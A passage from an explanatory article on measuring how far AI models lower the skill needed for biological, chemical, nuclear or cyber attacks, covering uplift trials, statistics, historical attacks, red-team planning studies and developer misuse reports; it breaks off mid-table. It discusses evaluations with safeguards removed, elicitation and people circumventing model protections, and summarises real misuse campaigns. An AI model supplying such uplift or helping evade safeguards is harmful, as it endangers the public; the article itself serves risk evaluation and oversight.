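# Measuring how much AI lowers the skill needed for catastrophic misuse, and how that changes over time

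## What a skill threshold is and how AI could lower it

Some attacks, such as releasing a contagious pathogen or hacking into computers to disable hospitals or a power grid, could kill or injure very many people. So far, such attacks have required expertise that few people have. The skill threshold of a harmful task is the least expertise a person or group needs to have a given chance of carrying it out. Researchers, governments and AI companies are now trying to measure whether AI models, especially the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, lower that threshold by giving untrained people knowledge that once required years of study or a willing teacher.

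These measurements already affect what the public can use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A novice is a person with little or no training in the field tested, though each study draws the line differently. Failing to rule out such help is a weaker result than demonstrating it, and much of the disagreement in this field is about how much weaker it is.

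### Why expertise has limited mass harm

Causing large-scale harm takes both a motive and the ability to act on it. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that the same person seldom has both. Someone able to make and release a dangerous pathogen, he reasons, probably has a doctorate, a disciplined temperament and a career to lose, while the people most drawn to indiscriminate killing mostly lack the training. An AI model that could guide an average person through a long process, correcting mistakes along the way, would break that pattern by increasing the number of people able to do harm, even if the number who want to stayed the same.

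Amodei also says the best objection is that an attack requiring months of careful work may not suit the people AI would help most, and that biological weapons may not appeal to them anyway. He replies that ideologically motivated terrorists do invest that kind of effort, and that the motive only has to arise once. Both the objection and the reply concern attackers' intent, which no test of an AI model measures.

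### Why the threshold is a curve

A skill threshold is the level of skill that gives a chosen chance of success at a task. No level of skill cleanly separates people who succeed from people who fail, because trained people can fail at hard tasks and beginners occasionally succeed. The chance of success instead rises with skill, and a one-in-two chance takes much more expertise than a one-in-a-hundred chance. It also depends on conditions such as the size of the group and the time it has.

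AI may raise some parts of this curve more than others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists in the field itself would mostly gain speed and breadth. A well-resourced state programme might gain little relative to what it can already do, but even a modest gain there could matter a great deal. These are mostly expectations rather than trial results, but they support the review's recommendation that evaluators report results separately for each level of expertise, since a trial with novices measures only one part of the curve.

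### Skill and the other barriers

An attacker needs more than skill. The table lists the main barriers and describes, in general terms, how an AI model might affect each one and how a typical study with volunteers treats it.

| Barrier | What an AI model might change | How a study with volunteers treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Explains, plans and helps to find mistakes | Measures it, on the chosen tasks |
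| Intent | Little directly, though an easier path might tempt more people | Leaves it out |
| Money | May replace some paid expertise, but buys no equipment | Leaves it out; the researchers pay |
| Materials | Provides information, but suppliers and legal controls remain | Leaves them out or supplies them |
| Time | May shorten reading, planning and correction | Sets the same limit for everyone |
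| Avoiding detection | May offer advice, but a company that hosts a model can also monitor its use | Leaves it out |

Researchers have to leave much out of these trials. In the largest laboratory one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices an equipped laboratory, a stock of materials, hourly pay and 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They caution that their results do not show whether participants could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic similarly cautions that its own trials, in which people wrote plans, do not cover access to materials, persistence or tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to write down).

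These omissions bias the results in different directions. Free materials make success easier than it would be for a real novice, while a fixed schedule makes it harder than it would be for a determined person with several years. Paid volunteers may try less hard than someone committed to a cause, or harder than someone who would have given up early.

Some barriers are also falling for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Anthropic points to cheaper commercial services and standardised laboratory kits. So if more novices succeed at a task in 2026 than in 2020, AI may not be the cause. To measure AI's effect, researchers need to compare novices with and without AI during the same period.

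### What an uplift study compares

Uplift is how much better people perform with access to an AI model than the same kind of people perform without it. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance, the UK's AI institute applies it to studies of help for people with harmful aims, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The same work prefers "treatment effect", because "uplift" presupposes that AI helps. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, likewise call "human uplift study" a misnomer, since some of these studies find no gain. The term remains in use, and a study of uplift can find none or a loss.

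The control group works without the model, usually with only the internet, because a would-be attacker has at least that. A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so differences in talent or motivation tend to even out and researchers can attribute a remaining gap to the model. Hidden AI use in the control group makes uplift look smaller than it is, and it has become difficult to prevent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI answers and that participants can consult a chatbot after hours. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network, but 4 of the 76 people in their control group still reported occasional use.

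It would be unethical to ask volunteers to build a weapon, so researchers give them a harmless proxy task that requires similar skills. Researchers then have to judge how well the results apply to building a weapon, because the trial cannot test that. If the proxy is so easy that nearly everyone passes, or so hard that nearly everyone fails, the results will hide differences between the groups.

A second point of comparison is the expert baseline, the score that human specialists reach on the same test. This baseline can be surprisingly low. Chan and colleagues report that on one test of virology troubleshooting, virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%, while the leading model scored 43.8%. This result compares a model with specialists on written questions, but it does not establish what a novice could do with the model's answers.

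### Testing with safeguards on and off

Safeguards are measures, such as refusals, filters and account checks, that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "pre-mitigation" model, which refuses nothing, from the "post-mitigation" model that the public normally uses.

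Testing with safeguards off estimates what an attacker could obtain from a model after bypassing its safeguards or stealing it. This matters most for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot undo the release and users can remove the protections. The estimate may still be too low if the testers are poor at elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and practice to bring out the ability a model has. Testing with safeguards on estimates what a user of the public service could obtain. Bowen and colleagues treat this second estimate as a lower bound on possible harm, since people keep finding new ways past protections.

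If a trial with safeguards on shows no uplift, the model may lack the ability to help, or the safeguards may have prevented it from helping. Running a test with safeguards off is the only way to tell which. If the model lacks the ability, wider release might be acceptable. If the safeguards prevented it from helping, a company might offer the model through a monitored service, but publishing its parameters would be unsafe.

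Safeguards can also be only partly off. Bowen and colleagues found that companies used phrases such as "low-refusal" and "without guardrails" but didn't report how often the model still refused. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen questions and answers. Turning those off does not by itself remove refusals that a model learned in training.

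### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers recruit 200 novices, randomly assign them to two groups of 100, and give everyone the same proxy task. Two people succeed in the control group, and six succeed in the group with access to the AI model.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 6% ÷ 2% | 3 |
| Difference | 6% − 2% | 4 percentage points |
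| Odds ratio | (6 ÷ 94) ÷ (2 ÷ 98) | about 3.1 |

The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. Odds are successes divided by failures, and the odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare but diverge as it becomes more common. If 50 of 100 people succeeded without AI and 75 of 100 succeeded with it, the risk ratio would be 1.5 and the odds ratio 3. Someone who read that odds ratio as a risk ratio would badly overstate the effect.

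A ratio also doesn't show how likely success was to begin with. Tripling a chance of 2 in 100 adds 4 successes per 100 attempts, while tripling a chance of 2 in a million adds 4 per million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms for this reason, and notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Amodei writes that models in mid-2025 were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in some relevant areas. How much this matters in practice depends on the starting likelihood, which his essay does not give.

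Whether the invented model "lowered the threshold" to novice level depends on the chance of success chosen beforehand as the cutoff. With a cutoff of 5 in 100 it did, because the model raises novices' chance from below the cutoff to above it. It did not with a cutoff of 1 in 100, which novices already exceeded without the model, or 10 in 100, which they still don't reach with it.

Two and six are such small counts that chance alone could produce the gap. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Here, a standard approximation gives an interval for the risk ratio of about 0.6, which would mean that AI hindered people, to about 14.5. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would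 shrink to roughly 1.8 to 4.9, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for the gap.

Real trials have the same problem. Hong and colleagues observed success rates of 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it on their main outcome, a risk ratio of 0.79 with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not significant, but the interval is wide enough that AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

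### Added risk and total risk

Every uplift figure depends on what the control group is allowed to use, and marginal risk similarly depends on the chosen baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as the difference from that baseline and absolute risk as the total amount. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate, because catastrophes are too rare to provide much evidence about their overall probability.

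The difficulty is choosing a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world with only 2023-level technology with a world that already includes the most risk-enabling models available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. The second baseline can be sensible, because a company deciding whether to release a model reasonably wants to know what the release would change. If an equally capable model is already free to download, another one may change little.

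But small changes accumulate. In the invented example, suppose that six models appear one after another and each raises novices' success rate by a fifth over its predecessor. The rate triples, from 2% with the internet alone to 2.4, 2.9, 3.5, 4.1, 5.0 and finally 6.0%. No step adds more than one percentage point, and a trial with 100 people per group would be very unlikely to detect any single step.

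*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this danger as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk climbs while each comparison looks acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects most strongly to moving baselines for open-weight models, because a company cannot withdraw a published model as it can a hosted one. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), modellers keep the starting point in view by first estimating risk without language models, from historical rates and case studies, and then estimating what the models add. A drawback of a fixed baseline is that, as AI spreads through ordinary software, it becomes harder to recruit a control group that works as people did in 2023.

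### What each kind of evidence observes

Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of study, because each captures a different part of the work. Past attacks and plots involve people with real intent who faced every barrier at once, but they are few, and most came before capable AI models. In planning studies, experts grade volunteers' plans, but nobody carries them out. Written and computer-based tests measure whether people or models give correct answers. Laboratory trials measure whether people can carry out physical work on proxy tasks. In cyberattack trials, people try to break into practice computer systems, which can be close to the real activity because both take place on a computer. Other tests measure what a model completes without a human user, and researchers must then judge how much of that ability a person of a given skill could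 use.

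## What past attacks and plots show about the expertise needed

Long before there were trials with AI models, researchers estimated how much skill an attack requires by comparing what past attackers knew and owned with what they achieved. Such cases are rare. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, counts only two known efforts by non-state actors to produce a biological agent and spread it through the air: the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's in the 1990s and the anthrax letters of 2001.

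### How researchers code a case

A case record should cover who took part, their training, the resources available to them, how long they worked and what happened. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) divides an attacker's capacities into six attributes: skill with AI models, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Coding each attribute separately lets researchers describe, for instance, a small extremist cell with little money but a lot of knowledge and patience.

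Zhang divides prior knowledge into five levels. People at the first level know nothing relevant. Those at the second know the concepts and can follow a protocol, those at the third can plan an approach, and those at the fourth can carry out the work and fix problems independently. The fifth level is intuitive mastery. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, uses three broader categories. Novices have a general education and no specific expertise. Sub-experts have advanced theoretical knowledge of a relevant discipline but have never worked on weapons. Experts have both theoretical knowledge and practical experience.

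Practical experience is often harder to document than degrees. The head of Aum's biological programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then begun doctoral studies in virology, but Bleek notes that he was not a microbiologist and lacked practical know-how with bacteria, the organisms the cult tried to use. His education made him at least a sub-expert on paper, but he may have been closer to a beginner in the laboratory.

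Deciding whether a programme succeeded is just as difficult. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* compares the biological weapons programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum. In an exchange about the book, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), the political scientist Jacques Hymans complained that the book never properly defines success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a footnote defines a working weapon as one that can "produce mass casualty effects, not simply highly localized contamination".

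By Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's definition, the South African programme failed, but Hymans points out that it did what it was mainly asked to do, which was to supply assassination weapons. The two also disagree about an accident in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk. Hymans argues that the leak might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that the material was still under development and not yet a weapon. That is a good reason to leave the leak out of an estimate of the skill needed to build a military weapon, but not out of an estimate of the skill needed to kill many people.

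### Three attacks

In 1984, followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh living in an Oregon commune deliberately caused an outbreak of food poisoning in a nearby town. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. The commune had money and its own medical service, and the nurse who ran that service oversaw the work. A reviewer in the exchange with Eden and colleagues suggested that *Barriers to Bioweapons* should have included the attack as its most primitive case. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had excluded it because the attackers used a crude method meant for local contamination. The case is good evidence that people with ordinary medical training could make hundreds of others ill, but weak evidence about mass killing, which requires different abilities.

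Aum Shinrikyo had far greater resources. According to Bleek, it grew from about 4,000 members in 1989 to about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, controlled some two dozen properties there, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its senior members included a medical doctor as well as the would-be virologist. Roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the cult's crimes. They repeatedly attempted biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, and as far as anyone can tell, these harmed no one. Some members accidentally exposed themselves to the material and did not fall ill.

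On 20 March 1995 members of the cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The same organisation, with the same leader and the same money, succeeded with chemical weapons and failed with biological ones, which is about as close to a controlled comparison as historical cases come. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the main study of the cult, attributed the difference to practical experience. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he says that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas the chemical work was familiar to people with suitable training in chemistry.

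That explanation is plausible, but the case can't prove it. Bleek judges that any one of several faults in the biological programme could have caused it to fail, and that bungling contributed as much to the failure as the inherent difficulty of the work. The cult had a short attention span and a leader who changed direction on a whim. After the police arrested three of its leaders over a land purchase in 1990, it dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid. A calmer group with the same training might have done better, but it's impossible to say how much better.

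The sender of the 2001 anthrax letters is the opposite case, with a great deal of skill but few resources beyond the workplace. The letters killed five people and infected 17 others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) summarises the investigators' view that the sender had specialist knowledge and access to highly sophisticated laboratory equipment. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army biodefence laboratory who had worked with anthrax for many years. Ivins had died in 2008, so no court tested that conclusion, and a 2011 National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the material came from. Coding the sender as an expert is probably right, despite the uncertainty about the attribution behind it.

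A successful attack sets an upper limit on the skill needed, because what the attacker knew was enough at least once. It does not show that someone with less training would have failed. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the attacker may have lacked skill, luck, patience or competent management. The 2001 anthrax letters show that a specialist with a well-equipped laboratory could kill several people, but they don't show how much less skill would have been enough.

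### The Nth Country Experiment

Researchers can't choose how much training the attackers in historical cases had, but the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, ran an experiment in 1964 in which it chose the participants' level of training. It asked recent physics PhDs to produce a credible design for a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. US officials were worried at the time about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state would get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has released much of what the US government will let the public see about the experiment.

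Two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, began the work. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers and ask for unclassified technical help. The organisers expected the project to last a year, but it took almost three years and about three person-years of effort. The physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because the organisers were afraid that facial expressions might reveal whether the work was on the right track.

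The laboratory considered the experiment a success, and a State Department notice at the time described the result as a workable design. Dobson later recalled a senior weapons designer telling the team that their device would have exploded with a force comparable to the Hiroshima bomb. It is hard to say more about the design because the government has removed the technical conclusions from the released reports. According to the Nuclear Museum, some experts doubted the physicists' confidence, including F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, who wrote a critique of the design.

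Even if the design was sound, the experiment supports only a narrow estimate of the skill threshold. At a briefing, someone asked whether any three physicists could have done the same. James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the report, suggested not, because the laboratory selected its researchers strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The experiment had one team, no comparison group and no participants with less training. It also stopped at a design on paper. According to estimates in the project's appendix, making the nuclear material would require a plant costing $60 million, several hundred staff and about $10 million a year to run. The National Security Archive still regards access to that material as the most significant barrier.

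The experiment resembles later studies of AI in several ways. The organisers picked people of known training, limited their sources, isolated them from hints and had experts judge their written work. It also left open how much more it takes to get from a sound plan to a working result, which the field has been asking ever since.

### The case for tacit knowledge as a barrier

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* applies the argument of her book to AI. She observes that since the 1980s, commentators have repeatedly claimed that a new biological technology would let untrained people make weapons. In her reading of the historical record, access to technology was seldom the main obstacle. Programmes struggled because they lacked tacit knowledge and could not get the many parts of a complex project to work together.

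Her strongest evidence comes from the Soviet anthrax programme. A Soviet institute developed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant's trained staff could not make it work from the documents, and made progress only after scientists from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to local conditions then took another three years, so getting from documents to a product took five years in all. She argues that if professionals with written instructions, samples and state funding needed help in person, a novice with a written answer from a chatbot is in a much worse position.

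She distinguishes several places where such knowledge is held. Individuals have some of it, and may do something essential without being aware of it. Some is shared by a team and tends to be lost when the team breaks up. More of it lies in an organisation's habits and working arrangements, and no single person has all of it. Secrecy makes this knowledge harder to build, because hidden programmes tend to separate people who need to learn from each other and often choose staff for loyalty over competence.

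She argues that novices cannot tell good AI advice from bad, because AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting advice can contain critical errors that only a trained person would notice. Even perfect instructions do not give the reader the manual skill to carry them out or the judgement to adapt them to a different laboratory. Experts can use the advice better, but they still have to test it at the bench.

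The other scholars in the exchange with Eden and colleagues mostly accepted her history, but two raised problems with it. Hymans noted that her American and Soviet cases seem to imply that a weapon of mass death is easier to produce than a battlefield weapon, which has to be precise and predictable and must spare the user's own troops. If so, the failures of military programmes make the barrier look higher than it is for someone who only wants to kill. Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, pointed out that the Soviet programme had so many management problems that it was a poor test of what newer techniques could do. It is hard to tell from its failures how much was due to bad organisation and how much to technical difficulty.

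### The case against it

In October 2026 scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published a direct reply, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing with four colleagues, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They object that the term "tacit knowledge" covers everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before, and that treating all of it as one thing makes the easy parts look as difficult as the hard ones.

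Jia and colleagues arrange the skills by how long people take to learn them. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision, or weeks without it. Running a procedure from start to finish, and recognising the common ways it goes wrong, takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing undocumented failures takes years. They accept that the need for this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but deny that it is always needed. They think the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so a motivated person could fairly quickly overcome the inexperience that a society might count on for protection.

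To show how common those skills are, they note that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology. Some entrants are still at secondary school. Amateurs also learn these skills in community laboratories and at home.

These figures show that basic laboratory competence is widespread, which is compatible with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. Most of the people counted also had teachers, working equipment and lawful projects they could discuss openly. The reply also depends on the claim that basic skills are enough to cause serious harm, which the figures don't test. The people who wrote the reply have relevant experience for judging that claim, but a full public demonstration would be dangerous, so outsiders have to take some of it on trust.

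Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows a determined person working through difficult practical chemistry, but it is weaker evidence about biology, because Aum's experience suggests that competence in chemistry may not carry over. Bleek records that the manifesto of the Norwegian attacker Anders Behring Breivik advocated biological weapons, but that no evidence has emerged that he acquired the means to make one.

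Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and SecureBio's scientists disagree less about laboratory work than the titles of their publications suggest. Both say that some know-how takes years to acquire and that some of it can be put into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mostly describes programmes that tried to produce weapons able to cause mass casualties, which required every stage from development to delivery to work. SecureBio's scientists describe the least demanding route to a dangerous result. Each could be right about the case they describe, because the skill needed depends on the harm in question.

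Researchers differ on whether AI can supply the missing know-how. Bengio and colleagues report that current systems can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge that people usually gain in the laboratory, and can help troubleshoot in real time over video and audio. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that any knowledge a model can put into words was already the easier kind. An experiment can test part of this by giving novices real bench work with and without a model, as Active Site did in an eight-week laboratory trial.

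### Misuse that AI developers have recorded

AI developers have begun to publish a new kind of case record, based on accounts they shut down. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It is the fourth such report Anthropic has published since March 2025. The company warns that these cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse.

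Five of the cyber cases give some information about both skill and harm.

| Who was involved | What the case says about skill | Harm that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage operators whom Anthropic links to the Russian state | Experienced, with their own custom tools | Stole mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records |
| Criminals suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion collective | Mixed; operators often may not have understood the systems they entered | Took more than a terabyte of data from one company, and data on about 200 client organisations from another |
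| A Chinese-speaking espionage group | Two members were undergraduates in computing and communications; one had interned at a security company | Targeted about 50 organisations and took students' and citizens' personal data |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | Had earlier broken into hotel-booking and finance platforms | Took about 26 gigabytes from one victim and sought $1.5–2.5 million for it; failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |
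| A lone French-speaking political activist | Built specialised tools, partly with the model's help | Took about 140,000 records, some showing people's political opinions |

All five cases caused real harm through stolen data, extortion and loss of privacy, but nothing like the mass casualties that concern this field. None clearly involved a novice. The undergraduates were studying a relevant subject, and one was already interviewing for a job in offensive security. The activist's case is the most suggestive, because one person ran a month-long campaign against political parties, media outlets and think tanks. Anthropic writes that lone individuals and loosely connected criminals sustained campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

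That claim is about uplift, which Anthropic measures differently from a trial. It looks at the speed, scale and depth of an operation and judges how much more harm the actor caused than they would have caused without AI. The company can use its logs to observe the harm done with AI, but it has to estimate the harm without AI because nobody watched the same activist attempt the same campaign unaided.

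Investigators often judge an unknown attacker's skill from the quality of the attack, and AI makes this harder. Anthropic now says that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, because a model can supply the sophistication. If so, cases from 2026 will be harder to code for expertise than cases from 1995, unless investigators can identify the attacker and check what they had studied. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that orchestration rather than technical skill now separated high-risk actors from low-risk ones. Orchestration here means roughly the ability to organise AI systems into a working operation. Zhang's scheme can record that change, which a single scale for expertise would miss, because it codes skill with AI separately from knowledge of the field.

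Anthropic's September report also covers biology and conventional weapons. Press accounts of the biological cases differ on what the users intended, which matters for coding the cases. The Associated Press story carried by WDBO says that the company blocked research that "could have led to biological weapons", a phrase that doesn't attribute that purpose to the users. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says that scientific researchers used the models to develop such weapons. If the Examiner is right that the users were scientists, these cases involve help for trained people and provide little evidence about whether AI can bring novices up to the skill level needed.

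Elgan (2026), in *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI*, counts six conventional weapons cases in the report: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The actors in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and they went back to the model to find out why. Such a failure would normally stay hidden, and this one became visible only because they asked a company's product about it.

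### What the record leaves out

There are too few cases to estimate a numerical success rate from history. Bleek identifies two known efforts to spread a biological agent through the air. If the anthrax letters count as a success and Aum's effort as a failure, the observed success rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 99%. Even that calculation assumes that the two attempts were comparable, although a cult with thousands of members carried out one and, according to investigators, a single specialist carried out the other.

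The count of attempts is also incomplete. The authorities did not notice Aum's biological attacks of 1990. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the sarin attack two years later. Even then, investigators concentrated on the chemical weapons that had killed people. Bleek writes that key members had apparently never been questioned in detail about the biological programme before the interviews, some of them on death row, reported in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011). If the cult had given up before 1995, its biological weapons programme, the most extensive on record for a non-state group, might be unknown today.

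Successes are much more likely than failures to come to light, so the known cases probably overstate how often attempts succeed. If, for example, 18 other groups had tried and failed without becoming publicly known, the success rate would be 1 in 20 instead of the 1 in 2 seen in the known cases.

Some people never attempt an attack because they believe it is beyond their ability, and that belief can change. The exchange with Eden and colleagues recounts that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, said his organisation became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Aum's leader, after his own failures, suspected that such talk was a trick to waste terrorists' time. AI could therefore increase the number of attempts by making success seem more likely, even if it didn't improve anyone's ability. Past success rates would not capture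 this effect, so it belongs in models of how many people try and which of them contribute most to the risk.

Developers' reports have different gaps. A company sees only the people who use its own service and are caught by its monitoring. It cannot see what someone does with an open-weight model on a private computer, and careful attackers may prefer to work that way. Companies also select the most striking cases to report, so readers can infer little about misuse as a whole from the proportion of skilled or successful actors in a report. And when a company bans a user partway through a project, it protects potential victims, but no one learns whether that person would have succeeded.

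Above all, a case shows one outcome for one actor, not what would have happened without AI. The French-speaking activist used AI and took 140,000 records. Without AI, they might have taken none, taken them more slowly, or found a partner with the missing skills.

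## Red-team studies in which people write attack plans and experts grade them

Past cases don't allow a comparison between attackers with and without AI, so researchers have used red-teaming, in which trusted people imitate an adversary. Some participants get an AI model and the rest have only the internet. Each person or team writes a plan for an attack, or a protocol for one part of it, and specialists grade it. Researchers estimate uplift as the difference between the two groups' average grades.

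### How graders score a plan

One fatal gap can ruin an otherwise good plan, so adding up points would make many plans look better than they are. Researchers have dealt with this in different ways. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, gave each plan one score for its biology and one for its operations, then took the square root of their product. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while a plan with two 3s gets 3. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), graders gave no credit for the advanced steps in a category if the participant had missed a preliminary one. Anthropic, separately from points, counts "critical failures", which are mistakes that would each make the whole procedure fail.

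Graders should also work blind, without knowing who had the model, because someone who expects AI to help may mark its users more generously. OpenAI's graders were blinded, but Mouton and colleagues do not mention blinding in their description of the scoring. Even with blinding, an experienced grader could guess who had the model, since people with one tend to hand in longer and more detailed answers.

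A high grade means that specialists think the plan is sound. It doesn't show that the writer understood the plan or could have carried it out, because participants can copy what a model gives them. Most participants in these studies had relevant training, often a doctorate in biology, so the grades are better evidence about people with moderate or high skill than about complete novices.

### The RAND study

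RAND ran its exercise with models available in the summer of 2023. Fifteen teams of three had seven weeks to write an attack plan, and each member could work on it for at most 80 hours. The main comparison used twelve of the teams, three for each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed AI models. The organisers aimed to give each of these twelve teams a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. Not all participants were bioterrorism specialists.

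Eight graders, four from biology and four from security, separately scored the plans on a nine-point scale from unworkable to flawless. They then met for two days. For each plan, the graders who had given the lowest and highest scores explained their reasons, and then everyone submitted a final score.

Teams with a model scored slightly worse on average than teams without one (3.30 versus 3.52). The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 64 of 100 such studies. The usual threshold for statistical significance is below 5 in 100. None of the plans was rated satisfactory.

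The scores published by Mouton and colleagues are compatible with a moderate benefit from AI. A 95% confidence interval calculated from them runs from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. Their conclusion that planning a biological attack lay beyond what these models could help with is therefore stronger than their data support. They estimated that the study could detect a change of about one point, and that detecting a gap of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams.

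Scores depended much more on the team than on access to a model. Among the eight AI-equipped teams in the main comparison, scores ranged from 1.98 to 5.11. The control group had only four teams, so one unusual team could move its average. One control team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and it got the lowest score in the group.

Three extra teams illustrate the same problem. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25 even with a model's help. The third was highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams. The chat logs and later conversations with the team suggested that this score came from diligent reading of published research rather than from the model, so it is not clear evidence that skill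 with AI can replace skill in biology. The team also started late, and only four graders scored its plan, without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

Refusals may also have hidden some of what the models could do, because the researchers did not test any model without its safeguards. One of the two models declined to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. The other was more willing, but it gave useful answers in small pieces that people had to check. Users' impressions were a poor guide to how much it helped. One team reported getting the information it needed from this model and then wrote the lowest-scoring plan of the twelve.

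### OpenAI's study of experts and students

In a study published in January 2024, OpenAI tried to avoid some of these problems. It tested individuals instead of teams, so that it had 100 results to compare. Half were experts with PhDs in biology and professional laboratory experience, and the other half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each half, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use GPT-4 and the internet, and 25 to use the internet alone.

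All participants answered the same five research questions in a supervised session of up to five hours. The biosecurity company Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions and based them on unrelated agents and processes, so nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. A virologist graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation, a second expert confirmed the grades, and an automated grader checked them again.

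| Average gain with GPT-4, on a ten-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

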